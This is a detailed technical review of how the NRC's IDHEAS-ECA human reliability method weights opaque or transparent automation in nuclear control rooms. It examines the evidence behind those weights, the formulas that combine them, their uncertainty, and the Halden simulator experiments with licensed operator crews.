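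The NRC tells analysts to assess the three base factors first, and then to leave out any attribute of the other factors that describes the same difficulty. If key information about the leak is missing or masked, the analyst should therefore enter 0.2 and not add SIC3 or SIC4 for the same problem. Selecting all three would give 0.208 × 3, or about 0.62, which would make the crew appear more likely than not to misunderstand a slow leak.

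This order of work favours the larger number, because the analyst considers a borderline problem under the information factor before getting to transparency. The attribute for incomplete information has milder levels, at 0.005 and 0.05, and the NRC's software lets analysts choose values in between. However, the task complexity factor has another attribute for key information that is "cognitively masked", with a base probability of 0.1. The NRC does not explain how this differs from the masked information that gets 0.2. One reading is that 0.1 applies when the information is on display but the situation disguises its meaning, and 0.2 applies when the crew cannot get at the information.

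*Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* (Xing and Chang, 2023), written by two of the developers of IDHEAS-ECA, links the same entries to a single design feature. The paper lists the attributes that each feature of a digital control room might affect. For workstations that help operators deal with degraded instruments and check whether signals are valid, it lists SIC4, cognitively masked information, and related information scattered across displays. These attributes come from three different factors. The list shows what an analyst should consider and doesn't require selecting all three, but it leaves the analyst to decide which one best describes a bad signal. Selecting all three would make the probability of failing to understand 0.1 × 3, or 0.3.

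The choice also determines how much improvement an analyst can claim for a better display. Suppose the plant adds a clear trend of the make-up flow beside the tank level. The second analyst would conclude that the information is no longer masked, which lowers the probability from 0.21 to 0.01. The first analyst might conclude that the trend removes SIC3 and SIC4, which lowers the probability from 0.03 to 0.01. The analysts agree about the new display, but because they disagree about how bad the old one was, one claims a twentyfold improvement and the other a threefold one.

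When an analyst is unsure whether an attribute applies to a human failure event that matters to a plant's overall risk, the NRC recommends a sensitivity analysis. The analyst adds the doubtful attribute, recalculates the HEP and reruns the risk model. For the leak, the analyst would report both 0.03 and 0.21, so that readers can see the effect of the most important judgment in the analysis, and explain what evidence about the display would establish whether the attribute applies.

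### Opacity counts only against understanding

SIC3 and SIC4 have no weight for detection, so an analyst who relies on them assumes that opaque automation does not make a problem harder to notice. The leak suggests that it can, because the controller keeps the level steady and the alarm silent, and operators might never think to look at the make-up flow.

These weights are missing partly because of how the NRC separates the five functions. It defines a failure of understanding, such as not knowing what a reading means, as one that happens after the crew has correctly detected the cues. Not looking at the reading therefore counts as a failure of detection. This sensibly avoids counting one error twice, but it leaves out how knowledge of a system guides attention. For example, an operator who knows that the controller will compensate for a leak has a reason to check the flow.

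Analysts can capture this problem through task complexity instead. If operators have to search for the information because no alarm or instruction directs them to it, the base error probability for detection is 0.05. If they have no cue and depend entirely on their experience and knowledge, it is 0.1. Adding only the 0.05 attribute raises Pc for the leak from 0.011 to about 0.06 and makes detection the biggest contributor. An analyst who treated the leak purely as a transparency problem would miss this increase.

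IDHEAS gives opacity no weight in decisionmaking either. The NRC assumes that the crew understands the situation correctly by the time it decides, so if the crew leaves the controller in charge because it misjudged the controller's limits, that counts as a failure of understanding. But a crew can be fairly sure that there is a leak and still not know whether the controller will cope until the next shift. The decision to take over then depends on the predictions that SIC3 describes as difficult. An analyst could use the task complexity attribute for ambiguous decision criteria, which has a base probability of 0.01, but would have to justify that choice separately.

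Masked information, by contrast, has a base probability of 0.2 for both understanding and decisionmaking. If the second analyst applied it to both, the HEP for the leak would rise from 0.21 to about 0.37. That would be reasonable only if a crew that had already identified the leak would still lack the information to act on it.

### Transparency can remove a penalty but earns no bonus

None of the 17 factors has a weight below 1, so the best transparency rating, SIC0, leaves the base probability unchanged. A plant with ordinary, understandable controllers gets the same result as one with an excellent display of everything the automation is doing and why.

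SIC3 also has a single weight of 2, whether the automation is slightly puzzling or completely unpredictable. If a designer makes an opaque system much clearer, SIC3's contribution to the error probability stays the same until the analyst agrees that SIC3 no longer applies, and then the whole contribution is removed.

The NRC allows analysts to represent conditions that help people by removing an attribute or by easing the attributes of other factors. For instance, training for a specific scenario can remove the penalty for unfamiliarity. Analysts could credit a display in the same way. If the screen compared the water entering the tank with the water leaving it and displayed the difference as a probable leak rate, the crew would no longer have to choose between several explanations. The analyst could then remove the complexity attribute, which would lower the probability of failing to understand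 from 0.01 to the minimum of 0.001 without any contribution from the transparency factor.

The other way transparency could affect the error probability is through recovery. The NRC says that new alarms, unexpected instrument responses and several different cues might help a crew discover its own mistake, and a transparent display could provide some of these. For example, operators who first blamed the flow meter might soon see their error on the screen. To credit this recovery, the analyst would have to choose a value for R without any reference figures, and show that the display offered a new chance to catch the error and had not already been credited with preventing it.

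When the base factors are at their minimum, SIC3 and SIC4 together would raise the error probability for understanding only from 0.001 to 0.003, so removing them would lower it very little. In the IDHEAS calculation, improving transparency therefore reduces the error probability most when the task is already difficult for some other reason.

### The default for the main control room

The NRC's worksheet for documenting an analysis includes ready-made sentences that analysts may use to justify their choices. Analysts who use the one for transparency assign no impact to any action in the main control room, on the grounds that the systems "should be transparent to the operators due to their training." They are free to write something else, but the easiest option is to assume that transparency is not a problem.

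Both of the NRC's worked examples use this sentence. The first is feed and bleed after both the normal and backup water supplies to the steam generators have failed. The NRC's analysts mark the transparency factor as applicable because the plant is behaving unexpectedly. A few pages later they assign it no impact, using the sentence about training. These steps are consistent, since a relevant factor can have no effect, but the sentence doesn't cover the unexpected behaviour that made the factor relevant.

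In this case, the default makes only a modest difference. The NRC's probabilities are 0.003 for detection, 0.001 for understanding, 0.0012 for decisionmaking and 0.003 for action execution, which give an HEP of 0.0082. If the analysts had selected both SIC3 and SIC4, the probability for understanding would have been 0.003 and the HEP about 0.010, roughly a quarter higher. This HEP is well within the range of 0.0055 to 0.012 that the NRC obtained by varying other assumptions. The default would matter more for an event like the leak, where understanding is the main difficulty and the same two attributes raise the HEP from 0.012 to 0.032.

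The reasoning behind the default is plausible for a conventional plant. Licensed operators spend years learning systems with behaviour that engineers can write down, and they practise the main emergencies in a simulator. However, the NRC's definition ties transparency problems to unusual scenarios, which operators are least likely to have practised. The default also merges two conditions that IDHEAS-ECA otherwise treats separately, since training is a PIF with its own weights. The same reasoning would have given MCAS on the 737 MAX a weight of 1, because the pilots were licensed and had completed the required training.

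It is also less clear that the default suits newer control rooms. In the paper that accompanied their presentation, Xing and Chang write that digital systems may behave in ways that are less transparent to personnel, but can also reduce workload and simplify tasks, so the overall effect on reliability could go either way. They base this on two simplified cases adapted from real events, in which people maintained or operated digital equipment outside the ordinary work of running a reactor, and they call their analysis preliminary. Even so, an analyst who assesses a new automated control room should check the sentence about training before copying it. Better support for a weight of 1 would be simulator sessions in which crews correctly predicted what the automation would do after a sensor failed.

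## Where the weights come from and how far they can be trusted

Justifying a weight of 2 for opaque automation requires counts of people's errors with and without the opacity. The NRC keeps these counts in a database called IDHEAS-DATA and describes the weights in IDHEAS-ECA as integrated from it.

In 2020, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra presented a draft of the database in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. The draft has 27 tables, one for each of the 20 PIFs and seven for other matters such as recovery. The final version came out in January 2025, according to the NRC's *Research Information Letters*. The draft is therefore closer to what the agency had when it published IDHEAS-ECA in 2022.

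### The experiments behind a weight of 2

Xing and colleagues found no usable error rates for the transparency factor in expert judgment or in the operating records of nuclear plants or other industries. Many event reports describe opaque systems contributing to human failures, but NRC staff had not analysed them in depth. The remaining sources were experiments, mostly on flying and air traffic control, and some counts of accident causes. The Halden experiments used nuclear crews, but they produced performance scores instead of error rates and usually changed several variables at once.

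The table gives the main error rates in the draft. Where an experiment compared two conditions, the ratio is the first rate divided by the second.

| Task | Conditions | Error rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controllers resolve conflicts with correct automated advice | Without and with a display meant to make the advice transparent | 0.05 and 0.025 | 2 |
| The same task with wrong advice | Without and with the display | 0.30 and 0.10 | 3 |
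| People identify threatening targets | Without and with a display of uncertainty | 0.17 and 0.13 | 1.3 |
| People monitor a system while doing two other tasks | With an aid that is 91 per cent reliable, and with no aid | 0.41 and 0.03 | 14 |
| People watch for automation failures while doing two other tasks | Automation of constant and of varying reliability | 0.67 and 0.18 | 3.7 |
| 25 pilots fly four simulated events in which automation fails | No comparison | 0.55 missed the failure | – |

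Only the first three rows compare people who could see more with people who could see less. The third is the weakest of these comparisons because Xing and colleagues recorded accuracy (83 and 87 per cent) and warned that the study's measures were not error rates.

The weight of 2 therefore depends heavily on Trapsilawati and colleagues' air traffic experiment. Software suggested how to keep aircraft apart, and its suggestions were right 80 per cent of the time. With the extra vertical display, controllers' overall error rate fell from 11 to 6 per cent, and they resolved a conflict in 5.4 seconds instead of 7.8. The display presumably helped them see the traffic as well as the reasons for the advice, so an HRA analyst might well have counted some of the benefit under information or interface quality.

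Xing and colleagues summarise the evidence on understanding as a two- to threefold increase in errors. The NRC chose a weight of 2, the bottom of that range. But the threefold increase occurred when the automation was wrong, and analysts modelling a failure to override automation usually assume that it is wrong. A weight of 3 instead of 2 would raise the probability of misunderstanding the hidden leak from 0.02 to 0.03.

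The ratio also has to hold at error rates far below those in the experiment. Controllers made errors in 5 to 30 per cent of cases without the display, but analysts using IDHEAS-ECA may apply the weight to a reactor crew with a base error probability of 0.001. Nobody has tested whether opacity still doubles errors when they are that rare. The draft's method for turning data into error probabilities includes separating the effects of mixed factors and checking that the results are reasonable, so it requires judgment even when an experiment gives a clean ratio.

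This result is also difficult to apply to a reactor because the experiments behind the two- to threefold range used automation as a job aid, which people could consult while doing the work themselves. In a highly automated plant, the automation is the main system. Xing and colleagues found that in such cases poor transparency left people with unreliable or misleading information, and error rates were much higher. This gives some support to the second analyst of the leak, who treated the problem as one of information and arrived at 0.21.

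The other weight of 2, for failure modes that personnel cannot see, has less evidence behind it. None of the draft's rows compares error rates between hidden and visible failure modes. The entries under this heading are counts, such as Kwak and colleagues' analysis of cockpit automation accidents, which found that poor understanding of the automation was among the most common causes. Such counts are a good reason to include the attribute, but they cannot be used to set a weight, because they leave out flights on which pilots understood the automation equally badly and had no accident.

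The draft reports that poor transparency raised detection error rates by a factor of 1.25 to 3, but IDHEAS-ECA gives it no weight for detection. This may be because the detection experiments mostly studied how people and automation divided the work. The figure of 1.25 matches an experiment in which six pilots' tracking error grew from 72 to 90 as the periods of automatic control became longer. That experiment showed an effect of automation, but it did not vary what the pilots could see.

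### Seven placeholders out of ten

The NRC uses two placeholder weights. It assigns 1.1 when the only evidence that a condition worsens performance is qualitative, and 1.2 when researchers have measured the harm but the agency could not convert their measurements into error rates.

Apart from the row for no impact, the transparency table contains ten weights. Seven are the placeholder value 1.1, including the whole row for systems that behave in unintended ways under special conditions. The other three are 2, 2 and 10. In the staffing table, all 30 weights are 1.1. None of the 16 weights in the interface table is 1.1, because researchers have studied displays and controls for decades and often counted errors.

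The weight of 1.1 is a placeholder, not a finding that the effect is small. When a controller behaves in a way its designers never intended, this weight raises a base probability of 0.01 to only 0.011, which will rarely change a decision about the plant. The true effect could be several times larger, so an analyst who finds that one of these attributes applies to an important action should try larger weights in a sensitivity analysis.

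The weight of 10 for action execution when a system fails to reset as intended is harder to explain. Under the NRC's rule, it should rest on error data because it is not one of the two placeholders. But Xing and colleagues identified no data on how transparency affects execution. The interface table gives the same weight to a control that resets automatically without a clear indication, so the two may share a source, though the NRC does not say so. Anyone who relies on the 10 should first trace it in the final database.

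### Adding or multiplying

Even a well-measured weight can give misleading results if the formula combines it wrongly with others. The NRC paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the form of the IDHEAS-ECA equations. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reviews older HRA methods and reports on interviews with eight people who had developed or studied such methods.

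Baweja and colleagues found no precedent for giving three factors base probabilities and the other 17 weights. The developers thought some factors mattered more than others, but none suggested that a few needed different mathematics. Baweja and colleagues ask for more data to justify the split but do not reject it. The split matters a lot for transparency because it accounts for most of the gap between the two analyses of the leak.

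Most of the older methods multiply the effects of their factors. Their developers told PNNL that they did this largely by convention, and that multiplying appealed to them because it gives more cautious estimates. The experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed, on combinations such as heat and noise, mostly support adding the effects, as IDHEAS-ECA does.

Suppose that opaque automation raises an error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, and fatigue raises it from 1 to 3 per cent. The error rate for a tired crew with opaque automation will be 4 per cent if the effects add and 6 per cent if they multiply. Telling these apart would take many hundreds of trials with tired crews and opaque automation, which helps explain why so few people have tried.

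All but one of the developers believed that factors influence each other. Baweja and colleagues treat this as a possible argument for multiplying the weights, and independence as an argument for adding them. But weights can multiply even when factors are independent in the ordinary sense, as they would if fatigue tripled every crew's error rate regardless of the automation. PNNL recommends experiments on three factors at a time, which would at least show which formula fits better.

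The choice of formula matters most when the weights are large. For understanding, IDHEAS-ECA gives problems with procedures and training weights of 30, 17 and 15. Adding these weights raises the minimum base probability from 0.001 to 0.06, while multiplying them raises it to 7.65, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

Addition can also produce impossible values. In an exploratory analysis, PNNL combined the three most severe weights for each cognitive function with a range of base probabilities, giving 3,671 scenarios per function.

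| Function | Scenarios with an HEP above 1 | Largest HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20% | 18.7 |
| Understanding | 86% | 48.0 |
| Decisionmaking | 80% | 26.1 |
| Action execution | 28% | 19.9 |
| Interteam coordination | 2% | 1.8 |

The main text of PNNL's report gives a range of about 1 to nearly 50 per cent, which does not match this table, possibly because the percentages were confused with the largest HEP. The scenarios are deliberately extreme, so they do not indicate how often an ordinary analysis would fail. The two opacity weights alone would raise the probability of misunderstanding above 1 only if the base probability were more than a third.

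PNNL proposes an S-shaped correction that keeps every result below 1, preserves the order of the HEPs and leaves the base probability unchanged when no weight applies. With this correction, a weight of 2 would no longer exactly double the base probability, and removing a transparency problem would barely lower an HEP that is close to 1.

### How much doubt sparse data adds

Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, tried to estimate how uncertain an HEP becomes when the data behind it are sparse. They expect this to be a particular problem for advanced reactors, which will have more automation and little operating experience.

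The unknown weights were estimated using a simplified version of the IDHEAS-ECA formula and 21 rows of synthetic data that imitate the structure of IDHEAS-DATA. For each weight, every value between 1 and 5 was initially treated as equally likely, and Bayesian inference narrowed the range as error counts came in. Where a weight had no data, the range stayed as wide as it began.

In Radziszewski and Sakurahara's three example cases, the 95th percentile of the human error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. That is similar to the uncertainty in other parts of a plant's risk model. When a condition had fewer than three data entries, the ratio could reach 5 to 10. These results are preliminary and come from invented data, and the researchers are now applying the method to the real database.

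Transparency looks like one of the sparse cases, because the evidence for its effect on understanding comes largely from one air traffic experiment. If an analyst knew only that the weight for unpredictable automation was between 1 and 5, the middle 90 per cent of that range would run from 1.2 to 4.8. The probability of misunderstanding the leak would then lie between 0.012 and 0.048, whereas IDHEAS-ECA gives a single value of 0.02. The upper limit of 5 is also an assumption, and several IDHEAS-ECA weights are well above it.

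Radziszewski and Sakurahara also searched for research from 2020 to 2025 that quantified human error at microreactors, very small reactors that may run with few staff. Of the eight publications they found, only one applied a formal HRA method, and it used the base probabilities without adjusting them for the interface, the automation or any other condition.

### Opaque automation in other methods

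SPAR-H, an older NRC method from 2005, has eight factors. The closest to transparency is ergonomics, which includes the human-machine interface, so analysts have to rate unpredictable automation and badly labelled switches together. Unlike IDHEAS-ECA, SPAR-H allows a factor to improve performance as well as harm it, so analysts could in principle give credit for an excellent display.

Other developers have tried to include such benefits and given up. One who worked on Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a British method, told PNNL that the team spent a couple of years on it and found no consistent effect. The team called the benefit the "John Wayne effect" because a plant cannot count on having John Wayne on shift. This objection applies less to transparency than to an outstanding operator, since a display is there on every shift, but somebody would still have to measure the benefit.

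NARA and its predecessor HEART let analysts apply part of a factor's effect, which would suit transparency. If a condition has a multiplier of 2 and the analyst judges that it applies at 30 per cent strength, the multiplier becomes 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.3. IDHEAS-ECA has no multiplier between 1 and 2 for opacity.

Phoenix, another HRA method, has a factor called "confidence in information", which covers a crew that doubts its instruments or believes them too readily. This factor fits the leak less well, because the operators could be right to trust every reading and still not know that the controller was making up for the lost water.

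Korean researchers have concentrated on gathering better data by recording operators' errors in simulators of digital control rooms. The NRC wanted similar data to update IDHEAS-ECA, so it asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier studies and published the resulting report in July 2024. These data can show how often operators select the wrong control on a screen, but they can isolate the effect of transparency only if some crews work with more transparent automation than others.

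Cheng and colleagues conclude in their review of digital control rooms that current sets of factors do not adequately cover automation. This is too sweeping as a description of what the methods list, because IDHEAS-ECA has a transparency factor and interface attributes for unclear division of work and unexpected resetting. It is a much fairer criticism of the weights, since many of those for transparency are placeholders.

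Cheng and colleagues also have a point about over-reliance, which happens when people stop checking automation that has worked well for a long time. The draft of IDHEAS-DATA included over-reliance in the transparency factor, and it accounts for some of the largest effects in the draft. In one experiment, people with two other tasks missed 67 per cent of automation failures when the automation's reliability had been constant, against 18 per cent when it had varied. The transparency table in IDHEAS-ECA has no attribute for over-reliance. The nearest entry in the interface table, unclear division of work, applies only to action execution, but the failures in that experiment were in detection.

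## What the Halden experiments on transparent automation found

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that provide the most direct evidence about transparency and nuclear operators. All three used licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In Experiments 1 and 2, crews performed better when the researchers made component-level automation visible. In Experiment 3, automation carried out the operating procedure in place of the crew, and separate displays let operators follow what it was doing. The displays brought no clear benefit, and crews noticed fewer problems in the plant.

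There is little other evidence of this kind. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched two decades of research on safety-critical work and found 17 studies that compared more and less transparent automation. Only the Halden study concerned nuclear power. Twelve of the 17 used people without professional experience of the task, typically students or local residents.

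### Automation in individual pieces of equipment

Experiments 1 and 2 covered interlocks, controllers, protections, limitations and automatic programs. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides about related Halden work, defines the last two. Limitations keep the plant within its operating values, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

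With the traditional interface, crews had to infer much of what the automation was doing from its effects on the plant. The transparent interface showed this activity next to the components on the ordinary process displays. For example, a mark beside a feedwater valve might show that the controller was closing it. The interface also had dedicated displays with more detail on controllers and programs, and it gave operators spoken and visual messages about the automation's activity.

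According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with the transparent interface responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They detected more deviations in the plant, such as alarms, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also rated their tasks as less complex, even though they had more information to take in.

Operators' ratings of their own situation awareness depended on what the messages contained. In Experiment 1, messages identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and operators did not rate their awareness any higher. In Experiment 2, some messages also gave the cause, and operators rated their awareness higher with these than with simpler messages or no spoken messages. For example, a simple message might report that the feedwater controller had stopped, and a diagnostic one would add that it had stopped because its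 level sensor had failed.

In both experiments, operators rated their own awareness using a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that SART measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. In another study they reviewed, a test of what people knew showed a benefit that SART missed. The diagnostic messages in Experiment 2 may therefore have made operators more confident as well as better informed, and operators in Experiment 1 may have learned something that SART didn't detect.

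A bigger gap is that van de Merwe and colleagues record the direction of each result but not its size, and the abstract of the original paper gives no sizes either. An HRA analyst can't tell from them whether responses were faster by seconds or by minutes. Both sources also omit the number of crews in Experiments 1 and 2.

The two experiments appear to be the "Human-Centered Automation" studies that Jamieson and Skraaning list for HAMMLAB in 2000 and 2001. If so, the Halden programme's first analysis of Experiment 1 was less favourable and found no clear effect of the interface on how well the crew and the automation performed together. The benefit may depend partly on which measures the researchers analysed. Skraaning and Jamieson write only that the results "appear to validate" the benefits of transparency.

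### Automation that runs the procedure

Experiment 3 appears to be part of a larger HAMMLAB study from 2009. Nine crews of three operators each worked through eight scenarios on a boiling water reactor simulator. The automation was meant to take the plant from a cold start to half of full power. It carried out the steps and did some basic monitoring, and the crew had to help when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant.

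Greg Jamieson explained how such automation worked in slides printed in Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, a collection of talks from a Norwegian human factors forum. When the automation encountered a problem, it paused and kept the plant in its current state. It resumed the procedure after the crew solved the problem and pressed "Continue." In one of Jamieson's examples, it paused until operators dealt with a fault in the supply of steam that seals the turbine.

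One display showed the automation's status, its planned activities, and the steps of its current action, including any alarms. Another showed the plant's progress through the start-up procedure. Without these displays, operators had to work out the plant's state from ordinary process readings.

The displays made no difference to goal achievement, workload, situation awareness or how well operators thought they had done. But crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less. As with the earlier experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues give only the direction of these changes.

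According to Jamieson's slides, the operators liked the displays' overview, could better predict what would happen next, and trusted the automation more. They were less happy when the automation paused, because its strategy was then unclear, and they wanted more control over it. A vendor who had asked only for operators' opinions would probably have judged the design a success. But greater trust combined with less checking gives an HRA analyst reason to withhold credit until someone has measured how often crews miss a failure.

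It is also unclear what was compared. The slides describe conditions with and without the plant automation, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues describe conditions with and without the displays. If only one group had the automation, the automation alone could have caused the poorer detection. The second description is more likely to be right because, according to a summary of the 2009 study, computer scripts ran the plant as a highly automated one.

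### Why the benefits did not carry over

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, but they warn designers not to assume the same of automation that acts as an independent agent. This difference is plausible because the state of an interlock is a single fact about a valve, whereas a crew supervising automation that runs a procedure must follow its goal, its plan and what it has already done, while still watching the plant.

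van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators lacked the capacity to monitor both at once, and that the separate displays grabbed their attention. An operator who is reading about the next step of the start-up is not looking at a falling tank level. However, Experiments 1 and 2 also had some dedicated displays, and detection improved there. A separate display is therefore not enough to explain the decline. It may have mattered more that in Experiments 1 and 2 the most immediate information was beside the component it described, where operators had to look anyway.

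Operators did not rate their workload any higher with the displays, so distraction fits the scores better than overload does. People can lose track of one thing while attending to another without feeling busier.

Another possible explanation is that operators who had just seen that the automation was on schedule trusted it and felt less need to check the plant themselves. Such over-reliance would lead to fewer detections and fewer checks, just as distraction would. Designers would have to address it differently, though, because moving the information onto the process displays might fix distraction but not over-reliance. Records of where operators were looking could help distinguish the two. Distracted operators would be looking at the automation displays instead of checking the plant, whereas over-reliant operators might not be looking at anything in particular.

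The content of the displays may also have mattered. In Experiment 2, awareness improved when operators learned why equipment had failed. The displays in Experiment 3 concentrated on what the automation had done, was doing and would do next, and operators still found its strategy unclear when it paused. In SAT terms, the displays were strong on levels 1 and 3 but perhaps weak on level 2, the automation's reasons. The earlier experiments also used spoken messages, which operators can take in without looking away from the plant.

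Finally, the crews operated the plant themselves in Experiments 1 and 2, but in Experiment 3 they mostly watched and stepped in when there was a problem. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear pattern of benefits in the six studies where people only monitored automation. They classify all three Halden experiments as supervision, which includes some manual work, but Experiment 3 was the closest to pure monitoring.

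Every crew in the 2009 study worked under all the conditions, so the decline in detection can't be due to weaker crews happening to get the displays. With only nine crews, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a small sample explains a missing benefit better than it explains a decline.

The design cannot separate the effect of the type of automation from the effect of how its activity was displayed. This would have required two more conditions, one with procedure automation shown on the ordinary process displays and one with component-level automation shown only on separate displays. The displays would have been the cause if detection had suffered in both conditions with separate displays, and the automation would have been the cause if detection had suffered in both conditions with procedure automation. Comparing Experiment 3 with the earlier experiments doesn't separate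 the effects either, because the plant tasks, the operators' roles and the measure of awareness also changed.

Jamieson and Skraaning call the 2009 study a "complicated experiment" because it varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty as well as transparency. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of transparency if they balance these conditions, but from the average alone they may not see that a display helps in one situation and harms in another.

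Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2009 results to support their warning that too much disclosure can distract crews. The experiment supports this warning better than it supports the alternative, fail-safe automation that runs invisibly. Crews had better detection when the automation was hidden than when they had the separate displays, but the researchers did not test a smaller or better-placed display. The automation was also not fail-safe, because it stopped and needed the crew's help.

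### Higher awareness with two plants

The 2009 study also tested whether three operators could run two plants at once. Maren Eitrheim and six colleagues summarise this part in Johnsen (2010), *Fremtidige driftsformer og kontrollsystemer*, another collection from the Norwegian forum. Each crew worked through four scenarios in a traditional arrangement and four in a new one.

In the traditional arrangement, a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor ran one highly automated plant. In the new arrangement, a main operator normally ran that plant alone. An assistant operator controlled the turbine of a second plant by hand, while automation ran the reactor side. A work manager was responsible for both plants and decided when the assistant should leave the second plant to help with the first.

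Process experts scored the crews against solutions they had written in advance. Crews scored lower with two plants (p = 0.005). The effect was large, with staffing accounting for about two-thirds of the variation in scores relevant to the comparison (eta squared = 0.655). Scores were lowest when crews had two plants and the scenario became difficult, but the evidence that difficulty widened the gap was weaker (p = 0.064).

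The operators' comments help to explain this. Three of those who had worked as main operator felt they couldn't manage both the reactor and the turbine. Several crews also had trouble bringing in the assistant during a disturbance, because the assistant didn't know what had happened so far and needed time to catch up.

The researchers measured awareness by asking operators whether particular readings, such as total feedwater flow, had recently increased, decreased or stayed the same. Unlike SART, this measure tests what operators know. The researchers put the questions during a break in each scenario and again at the end, and compared the answers with an expert's. Someone who guessed would be right about a third of the time.

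Surprisingly, crews had better awareness when they ran two plants with the transparent displays than when they ran one plant. Blackett and colleagues later described the finding as higher awareness with two processes than with one, without limiting it to the transparent displays. Arigi and Eitrheim (2024) summarise it in much the same way in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*. But Eitrheim and colleagues reported a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of staffing depended on the crew's interface, so the result does not show that running a second plant makes operators more aware in general.

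Even the evidence for the interaction is weak. Its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and its eta squared was 0.058, less than a tenth of that for the effect on task scores. The awareness test has 64 degrees of freedom for error and the test of task scores has only eight, so the researchers also seem to have counted several results from the same crew as separate observations. Crew members who talk to each other all day don't give fully independent answers, so an analysis that treated each crew as one unit might have found weaker evidence for the interaction.

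If the finding is real, it has several possible explanations. Eitrheim and colleagues suggest that crews with two plants used the new displays more, and that they may have maintained their overview at the expense of their tasks. Blackett and colleagues add that the higher workload may have led operators to use the displays more, and that some operators found communication simpler with fewer people per plant. The change of roles could also have contributed. A reactor operator in a traditional crew can leave the turbine to a colleague, whereas the main operator had to follow both the reactor and the turbine, and so might have been better prepared for questions about either.

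The finding fits poorly with the overload explanation of Experiment 3. If the displays failed because crews had too much to watch, they should have helped crews with two plants least, but they seem to have helped those crews' awareness most. The summary does not break down the task scores by interface, so it's unclear whether the displays also helped those crews act or only helped them answer questions.

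Newer tests at Halden suggest a different conclusion. Arigi and Eitrheim describe eight crews of licensed operators who ran six small simulated reactors from one room, four crews with two people and four with three. When a reactor's power began to rise abnormally, every three-person crew noticed within seconds from the large overview display, but the two-person crews did not detect it for at least a few minutes. The larger crews often had someone free to watch all six reactors, while the smaller ones relied more on alarms.

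The 2009 study kept the crew at three people and varied the number of plants, while the newer tests kept the number of reactors at six and varied the crew size. The newer tests were exploratory and did not compare transparent with opaque automation. They suggest a practical limit on what a display can achieve, because every crew had the same overview but only some had a person to watch it.

### From scores to error probabilities

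The task scores in the 2009 study came from the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS), in which an expert gives points for each thing the crew should notice or do. In one example, a crew earned two points for sending someone to change a clogged filter and asking maintenance to clean it, one point for only having the filter changed, and none for doing nothing.

A score like this is not an error rate. Suppose ten crews all have the clogged filter changed but forget to call maintenance. Each gets one point out of two, so the average score is 0.5. If five crews instead do both tasks and five do neither, the average is still 0.5. But if the risk model depends on changing the filter, the observed failure rate is zero in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

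The table matches each measure to the closest part of IDHEAS-ECA. The matches are approximate because the Halden researchers did not design their measures around the method's five cognitive functions.

| Measure | What it records | Closest part of IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | How quickly the crew responds to an upset | The time required, which affects Pt |
| Detection score | Whether operators register alarms and other deviations | Detection |
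| Operation score | Whether operators take the expected actions and make the expected checks | Mostly action execution, but a missing action can start with a failure in any earlier function |
| Goal achievement | Whether the crew completes the task | The human action as a whole |
| Questions about recent changes in readings | Whether operators know what has gone up or down | Detection, and understanding to a lesser degree |
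| SART | How aware operators feel | Understanding, indirectly |
| Perceived task complexity | How hard operators find the task | The task complexity factor, not a function |

None of these measures isolates decisionmaking or addresses coordination with teams outside the control room. Understanding is the only function that IDHEAS-ECA penalises for opacity, and the experiments measured it only indirectly, since an operator can know that the feedwater flow has fallen without knowing why.

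Response time may be the most useful result for an analyst, even though it doesn't measure how often crews make the wrong diagnosis. If a better display cut the median time required in the NRC's lognormal illustration from 20 to 18 minutes, and the spread of both times stayed the same, Pt, the chance of running out of time, would fall about tenfold, from 0.0029 to about 0.0003. But that reduction depends on the slowest crews, who may not get faster even if the average does. For an action with hours to spare, Pt is already negligible, so an analyst would give the display no credit for speed.

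The decline in detection in Experiment 3 reveals a gap in the IDHEAS calculation. An analyst who decided that the displays had made the automation predictable would remove the weight of 2 for opacity, but the transparency factor would not prompt them to check whether the same displays had made detection worse. They would have to account for any decline in detection through another factor, such as human-system interface or multitasking and distractions.

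Made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose a display halves the probability of misunderstanding a slow leak, from 0.02 to 0.01, but raises the probability of not noticing it from 0.05 to 0.065. The chance that at least one of these functions fails goes up:

without the display: 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.069

with the display: 1 − (1 − 0.065) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.074

An analyst who credited only the better understanding would have reported an improvement.

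Measuring such probabilities directly would require more crews. Nine crews and eight scenarios make 72 runs, or 36 with each interface if the researchers divided them equally. Even if no crew had failed at a given action in 36 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is 40 times the HEP of 0.002 in the feed-and-bleed example.

Testing a ratio is easier than measuring a small probability, because researchers can choose scenarios hard enough for crews to fail fairly often. If opaque automation doubled the failure rate from 15 to 30 per cent, in line with the weight of 2 in IDHEAS-ECA, researchers would need roughly 120 independent runs with each interface to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is over three times as many as in the 2009 study. They would also have to define failure in advance, for example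 as not isolating the leak before the make-up water runs out, and count it separately from partial success.

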